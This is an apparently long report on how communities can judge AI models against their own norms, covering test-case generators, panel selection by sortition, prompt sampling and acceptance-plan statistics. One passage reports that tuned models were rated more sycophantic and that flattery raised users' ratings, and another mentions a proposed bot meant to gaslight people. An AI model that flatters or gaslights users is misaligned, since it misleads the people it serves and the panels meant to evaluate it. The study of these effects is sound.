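Kuo and colleagues compared Botender's test cases with ordinary ones in a study of 90 people who had experience of online communities. They recruited them through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Each person read one of nine bot instructions and two sets of five cases. One set came from Botender and the other from a simpler generator, which wrote relevant cases but wasn't designed to provoke anyone. Participants saw the sets in random order and didn't know which was which.

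Participants rated how strongly they agreed that people might differ over the bot's response in each case. The average was 3.9 for Botender's cases and 3.2 for the ordinary ones. They also rated whether each case revealed a way to improve the instructions, with averages of 4.1 and 3.5 respectively. They rated Botender's sets higher for covering a comprehensive and diverse range of problems, and most chose them as more revealing than the ordinary sets.

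Kuo and colleagues describe the differences for individual cases as small. They had also picked the nine instructions to cover a variety of pitfalls, so an algorithm designed to find pitfalls had many to detect. The participants were predicting that other people might disagree, and the experiment didn't measure whether members of any real community did.

The field trial came closer to that. Thirty-one people from six Discord communities used Botender on their own servers for five days, and each received $100.

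| Community | Participants | Members of the server | Proposals | Tasks deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close group of friends | 5 | 5 | 32 | 18 |
| Fans of an indie band | 3 | 17 | 3 | 4 |
| Research lab | 6 | 27 | 23 | 10 |
| Gaming community | 6 | 50 | 37 | 17 |
| Friends who socialise and play games | 5 | 66 | 28 | 16 |
| Student hackathon organisation | 6 | 429 | 14 | 4 |

Any participant could propose a change, and the others could edit it. After each edit, the software reran the saved cases so members could see whether fixing one reply had made another worse. Before voting to deploy a proposal, a member had to judge at least one saved case, which was meant to stop people from voting on the wording alone. By default, a proposal needed three upvotes before a member could press a button to apply it to the live bot.

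This has most of the parts of an acceptance test. The rule is set in advance, people who helped write the instructions apply it, and the result takes effect. However, the rule requires a certain number of supporters but sets no standard for the bot's behaviour. Three members could deploy a task even if its saved cases had mostly received thumbs down.

The three-upvote threshold also required different levels of agreement in different groups. Among the three band fans, it required unanimity. In a group of six, three supporters could approve a change even if the other three objected, because the default counts only upvotes. On the student organisation's server, three upvotes could change the bot for 429 people, 423 of whom had taken no part in designing it.

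The trial shows that seeing a bot's outputs can change a group's decision. In the close group of friends, somebody proposed a bot that would gaslight people, and members hesitated to approve it once they saw replies that dismissed people's feelings. In the gaming community, some members were uneasy about a task that referred to religion. After seeing the test cases, they were convinced that the bot was handling the subject appropriately and agreed to deploy it.

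Botender generated 95% of the 800 cases that members saved. Members said that 59% of their edits responded to specific cases and 37% to general issues. On a seven-point scale, they agreed more strongly that the cases revealed improvements (6.31 on average) than that the cases brought out differences of opinion (5.45). The band fans reported little disagreement, and one explained that "we all had similar thoughts".

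The number of deployments is harder to interpret because Kuo and colleagues required each participant to create or edit a proposal every day and each group to deploy at least three tasks. The band fans and the student organisation deployed four each, one more than the quota. The other groups deployed between 10 and 18, which suggests they wanted at least some of them. At the end, 30 of 31 participants said they would like to keep using Botender. But CIP's groups had been enthusiastic about their constitutions too, and five days is too short to see whether interest lasts.

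### Judging a model after training

Neither of these projects changed the model's weights. The best-documented case of a community judging a model changed by training involves an image generator in Montreal. For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked for two years with 30 community organisations, including a Congolese community centre, a women's centre and an LGBTQ+ centre. They studied generated images that planners can use to show residents what a new park or square might look like.

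In six workshops, 28 participants looked at images of existing public spaces and came up with 634 ideas about what makes a place inclusive. Participants and researchers merged, discussed and ranked these ideas, reducing them to 35 criteria and then to six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Participants also wrote 440 descriptions of places, and a language model generated about 2,900 more. Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image generator, turned the descriptions into pictures.

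Eighteen participants then compared the pictures two at a time. For each pair, they moved a slider towards the image that did better on a criterion, or left it in the middle. They saw three of the six criteria at a time, because pilot participants had found six too many.

The researchers used 35,510 of these comparisons to tune the generator by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model's weights to make preferred outputs more likely, without first training a separate preference model. DPO needs a single winner for each pair. If a resident thought the left image was better for comfort and safety but the right one was better for inclusivity, the left image won by two votes to one and the judgement about inclusivity was discarded. The model also learned nothing from judgements that neither image was better.

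*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) reports that 25 residents afterwards made 2,100 comparisons between images from the tuned model and images from the original. They preferred the tuned model in 700 (33.3%) and the original in 300 (14.3%), and had no preference in 1,100 (52.4%). The 2025 paper gives the same three counts but a total of 2,200, which is 100 more than their sum.

Whether this is a good result depends on the rule for accepting a model, and nobody had set one. The tuned model won 70% of the comparisons in which residents had a preference, so a community that looked only at those would probably have accepted it. A community that required it to win more than half of all comparisons would have rejected it, since it won only a third. If the rule had been that the tuned model should be at least as good as the old one, it would have passed in 86% of comparisons. A group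 that chose its rule after seeing these numbers could justify either accepting or rejecting the model.

The 1,100 neutral answers are also hard to interpret. According to the guide for the earlier comparisons, participants should leave the slider in the centre if neither image fitted the criterion or both suited it equally well. If residents used the slider in the same way to judge the tuned model, a neutral answer could mean that both pictures were fine or that both were useless, which are opposite findings for an acceptance test. Sencar and colleagues avoided this problem by letting their scholars record that both models had failed.

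*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) found that neutral answers were more common when two images looked alike or were of poor quality. But for inclusivity and diversity, they remained common even when the images were distinct and well made. Participants said that these criteria often depend on subtle or symbolic cues. A picture of a park can show a bench more easily than it can show whether a newcomer would feel welcome to sit there.

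The training worked best for qualities the images could show. Residents favoured the tuned model more clearly on comfort and invitingness, which also had more training judgements. The tuned model tended to draw clearer walkways and better seating, while ramps, tactile paving and multilingual signs appeared inconsistently. In one published example, the researchers tuned a version on accessibility alone and asked it for a shopping mall with wide aisles, ramps and accessible restrooms, but the picture had more stairs than the original. Requests for safe places could also produce images with police or security guards, which, as Mushkani points out, changes what safety means for groups that experience policing differently.

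Preference counts are a poor way to catch such faults, because the preferred image may still have no ramp. A panel would also have to judge each image against the criterion.

Most participants leaned towards the tuned model, but two judges who had joined the project late, after the workshops that settled the criteria, showed no clear preference. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that people less involved in the earlier discussions may see the improvement differently. Perhaps the others had learned what to look for or become attached to a project they had worked on. With only two latecomers, the difference may also be chance, and in CoVal, which had hundreds of newcomers, the newcomers agreed with the rubrics about as often as the people who wrote them did.

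No release decision depended on the residents' judgements. The participants discussed the outputs, but the researchers describe no vote on whether a planner should use the model. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) later reviewed the records of four urban AI projects, including LIVS and Mid-Space, the larger collection of images and judgements behind LIVS. The records described participation mostly as narrative and seldom linked a specific contribution to a change in a system. LIVS participants can trace one change, the cut from six criteria to three at a time, to their own complaints, but it changed only the questionnaire and did not settle who would decide about the model.

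### The nearest cases with language models

Hundreds of people have judged language models tuned on their own earlier ratings, though as individuals and not as a community. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers for a dataset called PRISM, and each wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought 530 of them back to talk to four models without knowing which was which:

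- an ordinary Llama model, with no further training;
- the same model tuned on ratings pooled from across the PRISM participants;
- a version tuned on those ratings that also learned a short numerical profile of each person;
- a Llama model with unchanged weights that received a description of the person as instructions.

After seeing one reply from each of four models, participants chose the model with personal profiles 31.8% of the time, the one tuned on pooled ratings 28.5%, the ordinary model 22.0%, and the one with personal instructions 17.7%. Choosing at random would have given each model 25%. After longer conversations, they rated the personally tuned model 5.8 points higher than the ordinary one on a 100-point scale, and the model tuned on pooled ratings 4.3 points higher.

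This suggests that people can notice, and like, the effect of training a model on judgements they made two years earlier. The pooled model did nearly as well as the personal one, which is encouraging for communities. The participants' stated wishes also seem to have lasted. When Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. However, it is easy to agree with one's own words, and nearly half of the participants edited theirs, usually only a little.

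Participants preferred the tuned models partly because their first replies were longer. An extra 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would choose a reply by 57%. After the researchers controlled for length, much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared, but the personally tuned model kept a significant lead. A language model that scored the replies also rated the tuned models as more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with these traits, even after the researchers controlled for length. A panel that reports only which model it prefers could therefore approve one that flatters its members and breaks their norms.

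PRISM-X is not a full test of a norm-tuned model, because the training used people's ratings rather than their written statements, participants never agreed on any norms together, and their judgements did not decide whether the model was released. Published work from 2025 and 2026 appears to contain no case in which a wider community wrote norms, a developer tuned a language model on them, and the community then decided whether to accept it. The project by Sencar and colleagues comes closest, but its three scholars of Islamic ethics are a very small part of the community that shares their tradition, and they had no say in whether the model was accepted.

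Other recent projects gather norms from the public but use software to judge the models' answers. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss language model whose developers asked survey respondents to rank the eleven principles of its charter by importance. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, then scored answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter, and the developers trained Apertus on the scores. Beltoft and colleagues propose repeatedly drafting, testing and refining constitutions for national models, but they report no completed test.

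The principles from Collective Constitutional AI were later used to test other models. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports an experiment with models tuned on PRISM ratings, some of which were selected or weighted to resemble the American adult population. The researchers asked the models questions about each of the 75 public principles and had GPT-5.2 rank the answers. The models tuned on more representative ratings ranked above one tuned on the full PRISM data, and the untuned model ranked last. The Americans whose statements had become those principles took no part in the ranking.

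## Who should sit on the review panel?

A review panel may have twenty members from a community of thousands. How well its verdict reflects the views of the rest of the community depends on where the members came from and who dropped out.

### What each group can vouch for

Panel members could come from four groups. For the Second Life Project's chatbot, these might be the people who wrote the parole norm, other people released after long sentences who had never heard of the project, the partners of people on parole, and caseworkers from a re-entry charity.

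| Source of members | What they can certify | What they cannot certify |
|---|---|---|
| Returning norm authors | The model does what they meant by the norms | Anyone else would accept it, including authors who dropped out |
| Fresh members of the same community | The model's behaviour makes sense to members who missed the writing | The model does what the authors meant |
| Affected people who took no part in the writing | They can live with how the model affects them | The model is faithful to the norms |
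| Delegates of community organisations | Their organisation supports the model | The organisation's members or clients agree |

The hardest choice is whether to include delegates. Some communities want others to decide for them. *Beyond the Individual* (2025), a study of research on online communities such as Wikipedia and the health-support site CaringBridge, found that members trusted their organisers to make decisions about research, partly because organisers "see it all".

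A panel can also go wrong by treating service providers as the community. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help screen reports of child neglect. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines the county's official records, which describe community engagement as a priority and mention six project-specific meetings, but treat service providers as the community. The records don't show that the county received, considered or rejected the concerns that researchers had documented among affected families. A caseworker on a parole panel could cause the same confusion. She knows the system well, but she may like a chatbot because it means fewer phone calls for her.

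A mixed panel is better than any one of these groups, as long as it reports each group's verdict separately. For example, a panel of 24 might have six members from each group and require two-thirds to approve. If six authors, four fresh members, four delegates and two affected people approve, the model passes with 16 votes, even though most of the affected people rejected it.

One argument against mixing different kinds of reviewers is that each group becomes small. In a group of six, one person changing their mind moves the result by 17 percentage points, and a community that has only 12 reviewers might learn more from 12 fresh members than from three of each kind. A developer could also quote whichever group liked the model best. The remedy is to decide beforehand which group answers which question. Authors could judge whether the answers keep to the norms, while fresh members and affected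 people judge whether the model is fit to use. Delegates could advise without voting, unless the members they represent have elected or instructed them.

### Open calls, nominations and quotas

Organisers then have to find these people. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 participatory AI projects and found that researchers usually recruited participants themselves, mostly through organisations, social media, websites, advertisements and formal events. Their papers often left out the details. Some projects did not include people who were hard to engage or only indirectly involved, such as patients whose health workers would use the tool.

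An open call attracts people with spare time and strong views. This skew is a minor problem in a participatory audit, where one determined volunteer may find a failure that everyone else missed. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) credits community-led audits with finding overlooked cases and mobilising the public, but warns that their sampling is less systematic than a researcher's. It suggests that researchers follow up the findings with controlled tests. The skew is more serious in a vote on acceptance, because the volunteers' approval rate may be very different from the community's.

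Nominators can find people with the right experience, but only among people they know. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their own interviews, for which they approached ten researchers they already knew of and spoke to five.

Quotas fix how many people from each group take part. They correct only for what the organisers can measure, and each quota still fills first with the people who are easiest to reach. Huang and colleagues matched their 1,002 American participants to the adult population on age, gender, income and geography. They set no quota for race because their survey company's demographic tracking could not support one.

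### How a stratified lottery works

Citizens' assemblies, which bring residents together to discuss a policy question, usually choose their members by stratified lottery, or sortition. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes two stages. Organisers first invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and those who accept form a pool. The organisers then set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and randomly select a panel that meets all of them.

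The quotas are necessary because some groups, such as graduates, are more likely to accept an invitation. But the quotas also give volunteers unequal chances of a seat. Suppose 100 people volunteer for a panel of ten in a town where 40% of adults have degrees, and 80 of the volunteers are graduates. The panel needs four graduates and six non-graduates, so each graduate has a 5% chance of a seat (4 in 80) and each non-graduate a 30% chance (6 in 20).

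When a panel has quotas for half a dozen attributes, volunteers with some combinations of traits rarely fit. Older methods filled the seats one at a time and gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, assembles a set of whole panels that meet the quotas and assigns each panel a probability. It makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on, before drawing one panel. In one real case, 250 people volunteered for 20 seats, so equal chances would have been 8%. The older method gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.17% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 4%.

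A selection algorithm can only choose from people who answered the invitation, so the six non-graduates in the invented town are still the kind who answer letters from strangers. A lottery also needs a list of people to invite. A city can use postal addresses, but the fullest list of people on parole probably belongs to the parole department, and members of the Second Life Project would have good reason to distrust a letter sent through it. A community like theirs might have to build a pool through several organisations and an open call, then draw lots within it. The pool would still be skewed, but the draw would prevent anyone from hand-picking the panel.

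Members also drop out after the draw. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Members who were young, Indigenous or from a racial minority dropped out more often, as did those with insecure housing or little schooling. Organisers often choose alternates, and some choose an entire second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, then pick the alternates most likely to restore the panel's balance. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) takes dropout into account in the original draw, so that the panel can lose members and stay balanced. Anyone recruiting people who have just left prison should plan for many of them to drop out, since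 many will lack stable housing.

### What a training experiment counted as representative

Researchers have also used sortition to choose whose ratings train a model. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* starts with 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers for PRISM, and uses LEXIMIN to draw a panel that matches the US adult population on seven attributes: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each group's share of the seats must be within 10% of its share of the population, so a group that makes up 20% of adults needs between 18% and 22% of the seats. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 members.

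The quotas apply to one attribute at a time, so a panel could have the right number of women and the right number of people without degrees, but hardly any women without degrees. The quotas also ignore where people live. Only 56 of the 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. A widowed Christian in Leeds could fill a seat meant for one in Ohio. The researchers call this a practical compromise to keep the pool large enough.

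The researchers trained one model on the panel's ratings alone, one on the whole pool's ratings, and one on the whole pool's ratings weighted by each person's chance of selection. An automated judge compared the models' answers against the American public's principles from Collective Constitutional AI. It preferred the panel model to the unweighted whole-pool model 61.8% of the time, and the weighted model to the unweighted one 52.0% of the time. The panel's balance may not explain all of its model's advantage, because the panel's training gave each rater equal weight, while the whole-pool training gave more influence to people who had supplied more ratings. The researchers also trained on only one draw of the panel, so another panel might have done better or worse.

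Matching the census can be the wrong goal for an acceptance test. A panel of 145 that mirrors American adults would include very few people who had been on parole. Useful quotas for the Second Life Project might instead cover years served, type of supervision, and whether someone had returned to prison for a violation. The paper calls demographic quotas imperfect proxies for values.

### When authors do not come back

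Returning norm authors present a different problem, because the organisers know exactly who is missing. In CoVal, Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 of about 1,000 original participants. They held no vote on accepting a model, but if they had, and 80% of those who returned had said yes, that would have been 548 acceptances. Acceptance among all the original participants could then have been anywhere from about 55%, if the roughly 315 missing people would all have refused, to about 86%, if they would all have agreed.

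That range is 31.5 percentage points wide because 31.5% of the authors are missing, so testing the returning authors more thoroughly would not narrow it. In PRISM-X, 530 of 1,500 people came back. At that return rate, the same 80% among returning authors would leave a range from 28% to 93%.

The decision rule determines whether the gap matters. Under a simple majority, 548 acceptances are enough whatever the missing authors think. A two-thirds rule requires 667, so at least 119 of the 315 missing authors (38%) would have to accept. That is far from certain, since people who disliked the norms or lost interest may be less likely to return.

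The best follow-up is to pick some of the missing authors at random and try hard to reach them, with phone calls, better pay and a shorter task. If the organisers pick 100, reach them all and 60 accept, the estimate for all 1,000 authors is about 74%, give or take 2.5 points for sampling error. If they reach only 70 of the 100 and 42 accept, the range is about 68% to 77% before sampling error, so the low end is only just above two-thirds. This is still much better than emailing all 315 missing authors again. If only the 70 keenest replied and 42 accepted, the range would be 59% to 83.5%.

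Organisers can also compare how the missing and returning authors voted on the norms. A large difference would be a warning, though similar votes wouldn't prove that the two groups would judge the model alike. For either check, organisers must ask for contact details and permission to use them while the community is still writing its norms.

### Do members need to know about AI?

Huang and colleagues asked about recent conversations and news to screen out people unfamiliar with generative AI. These questions would also have excluded someone who used ChatGPT every day but never talked about it.

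Filtering for interest in AI reduced spam, but in an acceptance test it could exclude the people a model is most likely to mislead. A practice question about the task would screen out careless participants without requiring that interest.

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) used a screen closer to this. They showed people a short video about AI bias and excluded anyone who then got either of two questions wrong. Their study is useful evidence about what non-experts notice. The 110 participants each read up to three of 13 descriptions of public-sector algorithms, which included systems for allocating housing and detecting immigration fraud. For each one, they rated how risky a mistake would be and chose from a list the groups it might harm.

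Most participants (81.5%) identified at least one group the researchers had expected, but on average they identified only 51.6% of the expected groups, even with the list in front of them. Everyone identified at least one for housing, compared with 29.6% for a tool that evaluates educational content. Participants identified race and national origin in more than 85% of the cases where the researchers thought them relevant, compared with 50% for gender, 43% for age and 29% for parental status.

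Their risk ratings were sensible. They rated mistakes in immigration fraud detection at 4.33 out of 5, and mistakes in optimising renewable energy at 3.20. Their ratings also rose with the researchers' own severity scores, but only by 0.14 points for each step on a five-point scale.

The researchers' list of expected groups was also a judgement, so participants may have left out some of the "missed" groups because they disagreed with it. The participants were paid Prolific workers who stood in for local residents and had no personal stake in the systems. A fictional social worker showed them how to do the task, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that his examples may have steered participants towards social equity. People with no knowledge of AI remain largely unstudied. The participants in *Queering the Audits* (2026), a workshop on harms to queer communities, had technical backgrounds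 in AI.

A group can make up for some of these blind spots. If five people each had an independent 29% chance of thinking of parents, at least one would do so 82% of the time. In practice, people with similar lives tend to overlook the same things, which is another reason to mix the panel. Jackson and colleagues found no significant link between demographics and risk ratings, and they favour deliberation over demographic sampling. But their study asked 110 people to judge hypothetical systems, which is a weak basis for dropping quotas, and it did not compare people with and without direct experience of a system.

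### Pay, language and distress

Reviewing outputs is work, so organisers should pay panel members for it and cover their travel and childcare. The fee must be the same whether the panel accepts or rejects the model. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawai'i, warns against leaving most of the auditing to marginalised members. It also notes that members bring different knowledge and recommends different levels of involvement. On a parole panel, all members could judge routine answers, and those who have faced a violation hearing could review the answers about hearings.

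Careful preparation can reduce the panel's work. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), researchers generated images in advance and selected distinct ones so participants did not have to report the same error repeatedly. They also wrote image descriptions for blind and low-vision participants and invited them to work in pairs with sighted people. The paper cautions that taking part may bring a community no immediate benefit, such as a better model. Before people agree to serve on a panel, they should know whether their verdict can change anything.

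Language requirements can also exclude people. OpenAI drew CoVal's original participants from 19 countries, but all of them had to read English. A panel chosen that way could not judge the Sinhala and Tamil answers that the Sri Lankan journalists wanted from their chatbot. Translating the answers into English would hide mistakes that a Sinhala speaker would notice.

Some outputs can also hurt the people who review them. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, describe testers who had nightmares, intrusive thoughts and guilt after provoking models into producing harmful material. They argue that acting as an attacker carries risks beyond those of reading, and cite an experiment in which people who gave simulated electric shocks to a virtual learner showed signs of stress even when the learner communicated only through text. A participatory audit is therefore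 likely to be harder on its members than a panel that reads prepared outputs, though a prepared answer about going back to prison could still upset someone who has done so. Members need a warning about the content, the right to skip an item without losing pay, and access to support.

In some communities, even asking members to judge replies may distress them too much. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) avoids this by training models on the replies that a community tends to accept, including in eating disorder support groups, so members don't have to label anything. But Gerard and Volkova warn that such behaviour is not endorsement or consent. A post may stay up because nobody felt able to object to it, so this method can't replace a panel's decision.

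### Who chooses the members

A developer has an interest in choosing a panel that will approve its model. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 AI practitioners. The guidance recommends involving outsiders to share power and anticipate harm, but the practitioners' companies involved them mainly for commercial reasons, such as customer value and compliance. In interviews for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023), practitioners described cost, misaligned incentives and commercial secrecy as obstacles to public participation. Neither study shows that developers pack panels with supporters, but a company that mostly consults its customers is unlikely to seek out other people its model may affect, such as the partners of people on parole.

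A recruiter independent of the developer would help but would not be enough. Mushkani proposes a public record of recruitment, consent and pay, and describes community stewards who manage all three and represent the community afterwards. Giving one steward all these jobs is risky, because a member who depends on the steward for the next paid session may hesitate to contradict them. Separate people should handle recruitment and representation, and the record should include how many people the recruiter invited, how many accepted, and how many stayed to vote. Delegates should also declare who funds their organisations, since a re-entry charity may depend on a grant from the parole department.

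## Which outputs should the panel see, and how many?

A panel can't read everything a model might write, so an acceptance test needs outputs chosen in two ways. In the first, the organisers draw prompts at random from the questions people ask and count the breaches, which gives an estimate of how often users will meet one. In the second, members of the community try to provoke the worst answers they can.

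Suppose members of the Second Life Project spend an evening looking for dangerous answers from their chatbot and find six that could send somebody back to prison. Because they went looking for these answers, they can't say whether users would meet one every day or once in ten years. A random sample can be used to estimate how often such answers occur, but it can miss rare ones. If a dangerous answer turns up once in 1,000 ordinary conversations, a sample of 150 will miss it 86% of the time, even though about ten people would receive it in a month with 10,000 conversations.

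The two methods can give very different results for the same model. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) reports that six language models seldom broke custom behaviour policies when they answered ordinary prompts. When an automated attacker planned whole conversations to provoke violations, all six broke the policies on a good share of the behaviours tested, and some did so on most of them. A community might have accepted every model after seeing only the ordinary prompts, or rejected them all after seeing only the attacks.

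US food container inspectors already combine the two approaches. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards for Condition of Food Containers*, they first scan a shipment for anything abnormal, such as leaking bags or blown cans, and may reject it immediately. Otherwise they draw a random sample and count the defects.

Counting failures matters because average preferences can hide rare ones. For this reason, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) reports violations of written principles separately from win rates.

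### Where the prompts come from

A breach rate applies only to the kind of prompts that were sampled. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The wider figure is less certain, because another sample might have been harder. A panel needs this figure, since users won't ask the same 150 questions. The organisers therefore have to specify the population, such as questions people ask a chatbot in their first year out of prison.

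Real conversations are the best source, if people will share them. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) gave 26 college students a browser extension for submitting their ChatGPT conversations and reporting what they had wanted and how it went. In two weeks the students submitted 206 reports, 194 of them usable. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, but they did not get what they wanted in 23.1% of the conversations.

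That figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT fails students, because Ojewale and colleagues asked students for conversations they thought worth reflecting on and told them to leave out anything sensitive or private. The second instruction probably excludes little about homework. In a study of a chatbot for people on parole, it would exclude the conversations about missed curfews and failed drug tests, which are the ones the parole norm is for. Donated conversations can supply good prompts, but estimating a rate requires a random sample of all the conversations, taken with the users' consent and without their names.

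A new model has no users yet, so the organisers could borrow questions from an earlier chatbot or a helpline. They could also pick members at random and ask each for the last three questions they had about life after prison, whether or not a norm covers them. That wording is better than asking for good test questions, which would lead people to send in the memorable ones.

Generated cases can fill the gaps. A language model can write 200 questions about parole in a minute, but they tend to be in complete sentences, and nobody knows how often a real person would ask them. Cases like Botender's should be used to search for failures rather than to estimate the failure rate, which they would inflate.

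### Drawing enough prompts for each norm

A simple random sample may include few or no prompts about the norm that a community cares about most. If one prompt in 50 concerns contact with a parole officer, a sample of 150 will contain about three of them on average, and roughly one sample in 20 will contain none. The remedy is to stratify, which means sorting the prompts by the norm they bear on and drawing a set number from each group. The parole norm needs more prompts than its share of use would give it, so it would not help to draw from each group in proportion to its size, as food inspectors do when they sample containers from each production code in a shipment.

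The organisers then have to correct for the extra prompts. Suppose that questions about parole officers make up 5% of use, and the panel sees 50 of them along with 100 other questions. It finds ten breaches among the 50 and one among the 100. The raw rate is 11 in 150, or 7.3%. Weighting by use gives 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1%, or just under 2%. A rule that limits only the overall rate could let this model through, even though someone asking about her parole officer gets a bad answer one time in five. The rule therefore needs a separate limit for each norm that matters.

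People who know the community should sort the questions. For example, whether to tell a therapist about a relapse looks like a health question, but if the therapist works for the parole department, it is also a question about the parole officer.

### Repeated runs

A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can get a good answer in one run and a breach in the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of when models refuse requests, found that a single run misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and it recommends running each prompt at least three times. Answers varied more at higher temperatures, the setting that controls how much chance enters. The average flip rate rose from 7.8% at a temperature of 0 to 19.4% at 1. A panel should test at the temperature users will get, even if another would make the model look better.

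Three runs of 50 prompts still give much less information than one run of 150 prompts. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a standard for industrial inspectors, assumes that defects occur independently, and so does the formula below. But three answers to one prompt tend to pass or fail together. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs. With three runs and a correlation of 0.8 (an invented but plausible figure), the 150 answers give about as much information as 58 answers to different prompts.

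To estimate a rate, the panel should spend its reading time on new prompts rather than more runs of the same ones. A single answer may not be typical of how the model responds to that prompt, but these errors average out across many prompts. Repeated runs are more useful in the search, where a member who finds a terrible answer can run the prompt 20 times to see whether it was a fluke.

### Long conversations

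A test that stops at the first reply will miss many violations. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a simulated user continued conversations from a benchmark of undesirable behaviour. When the model's first reply met the requirement, it violated the requirement within the next three exchanges in 45.9% of cases. The violation rate for individual turns rose from 25.6% at the second to 31.5% at the fourth. The benchmark's queries tend to elicit violations, so an ordinary chatbot would probably have lower rates, but testing only first replies would still understate how many violations its users encounter.

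*SEQUOR* (2026) followed conversations for 50 turns and found that models got worse at keeping to even a single constraint. Accuracy fell by up to 12% in three of its set-ups, including the single-constraint one. The decline can also be sudden. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), an automated judge scored how well models kept to constraints under pressure from the prompts. Gemini Flash-Lite fell short in 42.1% of runs after one turn and 78.9% after two, while GPT-5.4 never went above 21.1%. Both models could still recite the constraints, so a panel learns little by asking a model whether it remembers a norm. Both papers tested constraints given within a conversation, so their findings apply more closely to norm-prompted systems than to norm-tuned models.

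The students in the ChatGPT pilot reported failure 2.5 times as often in conversations of several turns as in single exchanges. Some of that difference is probably because people keep typing when the first answer is bad.

A panel can handle all this by treating a whole conversation as one output and counting it as a breach if any reply breaks a norm. Conversation lengths should match real use, so if 30% of real conversations run past five exchanges, 30% of the sample should too. Somebody also has to supply the user's later messages. Messages copied from an old conversation may not fit the new model's replies. A simulated user will respond to those replies, but may be far more patient than a person whose parole officer is waiting for a text. Having a member play the user is more realistic but much slower.

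### Keeping the test out of the training

If a developer has trained a model on the test prompts, a good result may show only that the model learned those answers. This can happen without bad faith if norm authors write example questions to explain what they mean, the developer trains the model on them, and months later organisers who are short of prompts reuse them in the test.

The organisers should therefore divide the prompts at the start, give one part to the developer and leave the rest with somebody the developer doesn't employ. NIST has begun to offer something similar for technical tests. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme that runs volunteers' models on blind data in a sequestered environment.

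Most communities will have no such facility and will have to send their prompts through the developer's own service, which will log them. They can limit the damage by waiting until the developer has finalized the release version and then sending all the prompts within a day or two. After the verdict, the prompts are no longer secret and are mainly useful for re-testing.

### The arithmetic of an acceptance plan

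An acceptance plan needs two numbers. The panel judges n outputs and accepts the model if it finds no more than c breaches. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the probability that a product with a true defect rate of p will pass, and the same formula works for a model's breach rate:

P(accept) = Σ [n! / (d! (n − d)!)] × pᵈ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, summed over d = 0, 1, …, c

Each term is the chance of finding exactly d breaches. For example, a plan might allow at most three breaches in 150 outputs. If the model's true breach rate is 1%, the chance of finding none is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22.1%. The chances of finding one, two and three are 33.6%, 25.2% and 12.6%. The four add up to about 94%, the model's chance of passing. If the true rate is 5%, its chance of passing is only about 5%.

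The table compares this plan with NIST's worked example, which allows three defects in 52 items, and with the parole group's invented rule of no more than two bad answers in 100.

| True breach rate | At most 3 in 52 | At most 2 in 100 | At most 3 in 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% pass | 92% pass | 94% pass |
| 2% | 98% pass | 68% pass | 65% pass |
| 3% | 93% pass | 42% pass | 34% pass |
| 4% | 85% pass | 23% pass | 15% pass |
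| 5% | 74% pass | 12% pass | 5% pass |

The first plan would be nearly useless to a community that considers a 5% breach rate unacceptable, because three out of four models with that rate would pass. The parole group's rule is much better, though it would still pass about one in eight. Even the plan with 150 outputs is unreliable in the middle of the range. A model with a 2% breach rate passes about two times in three, and one with a 3% rate about one time in three. Panel members should hear this before they start, so that nobody mistakes a narrow pass for proof that the model is acceptable.

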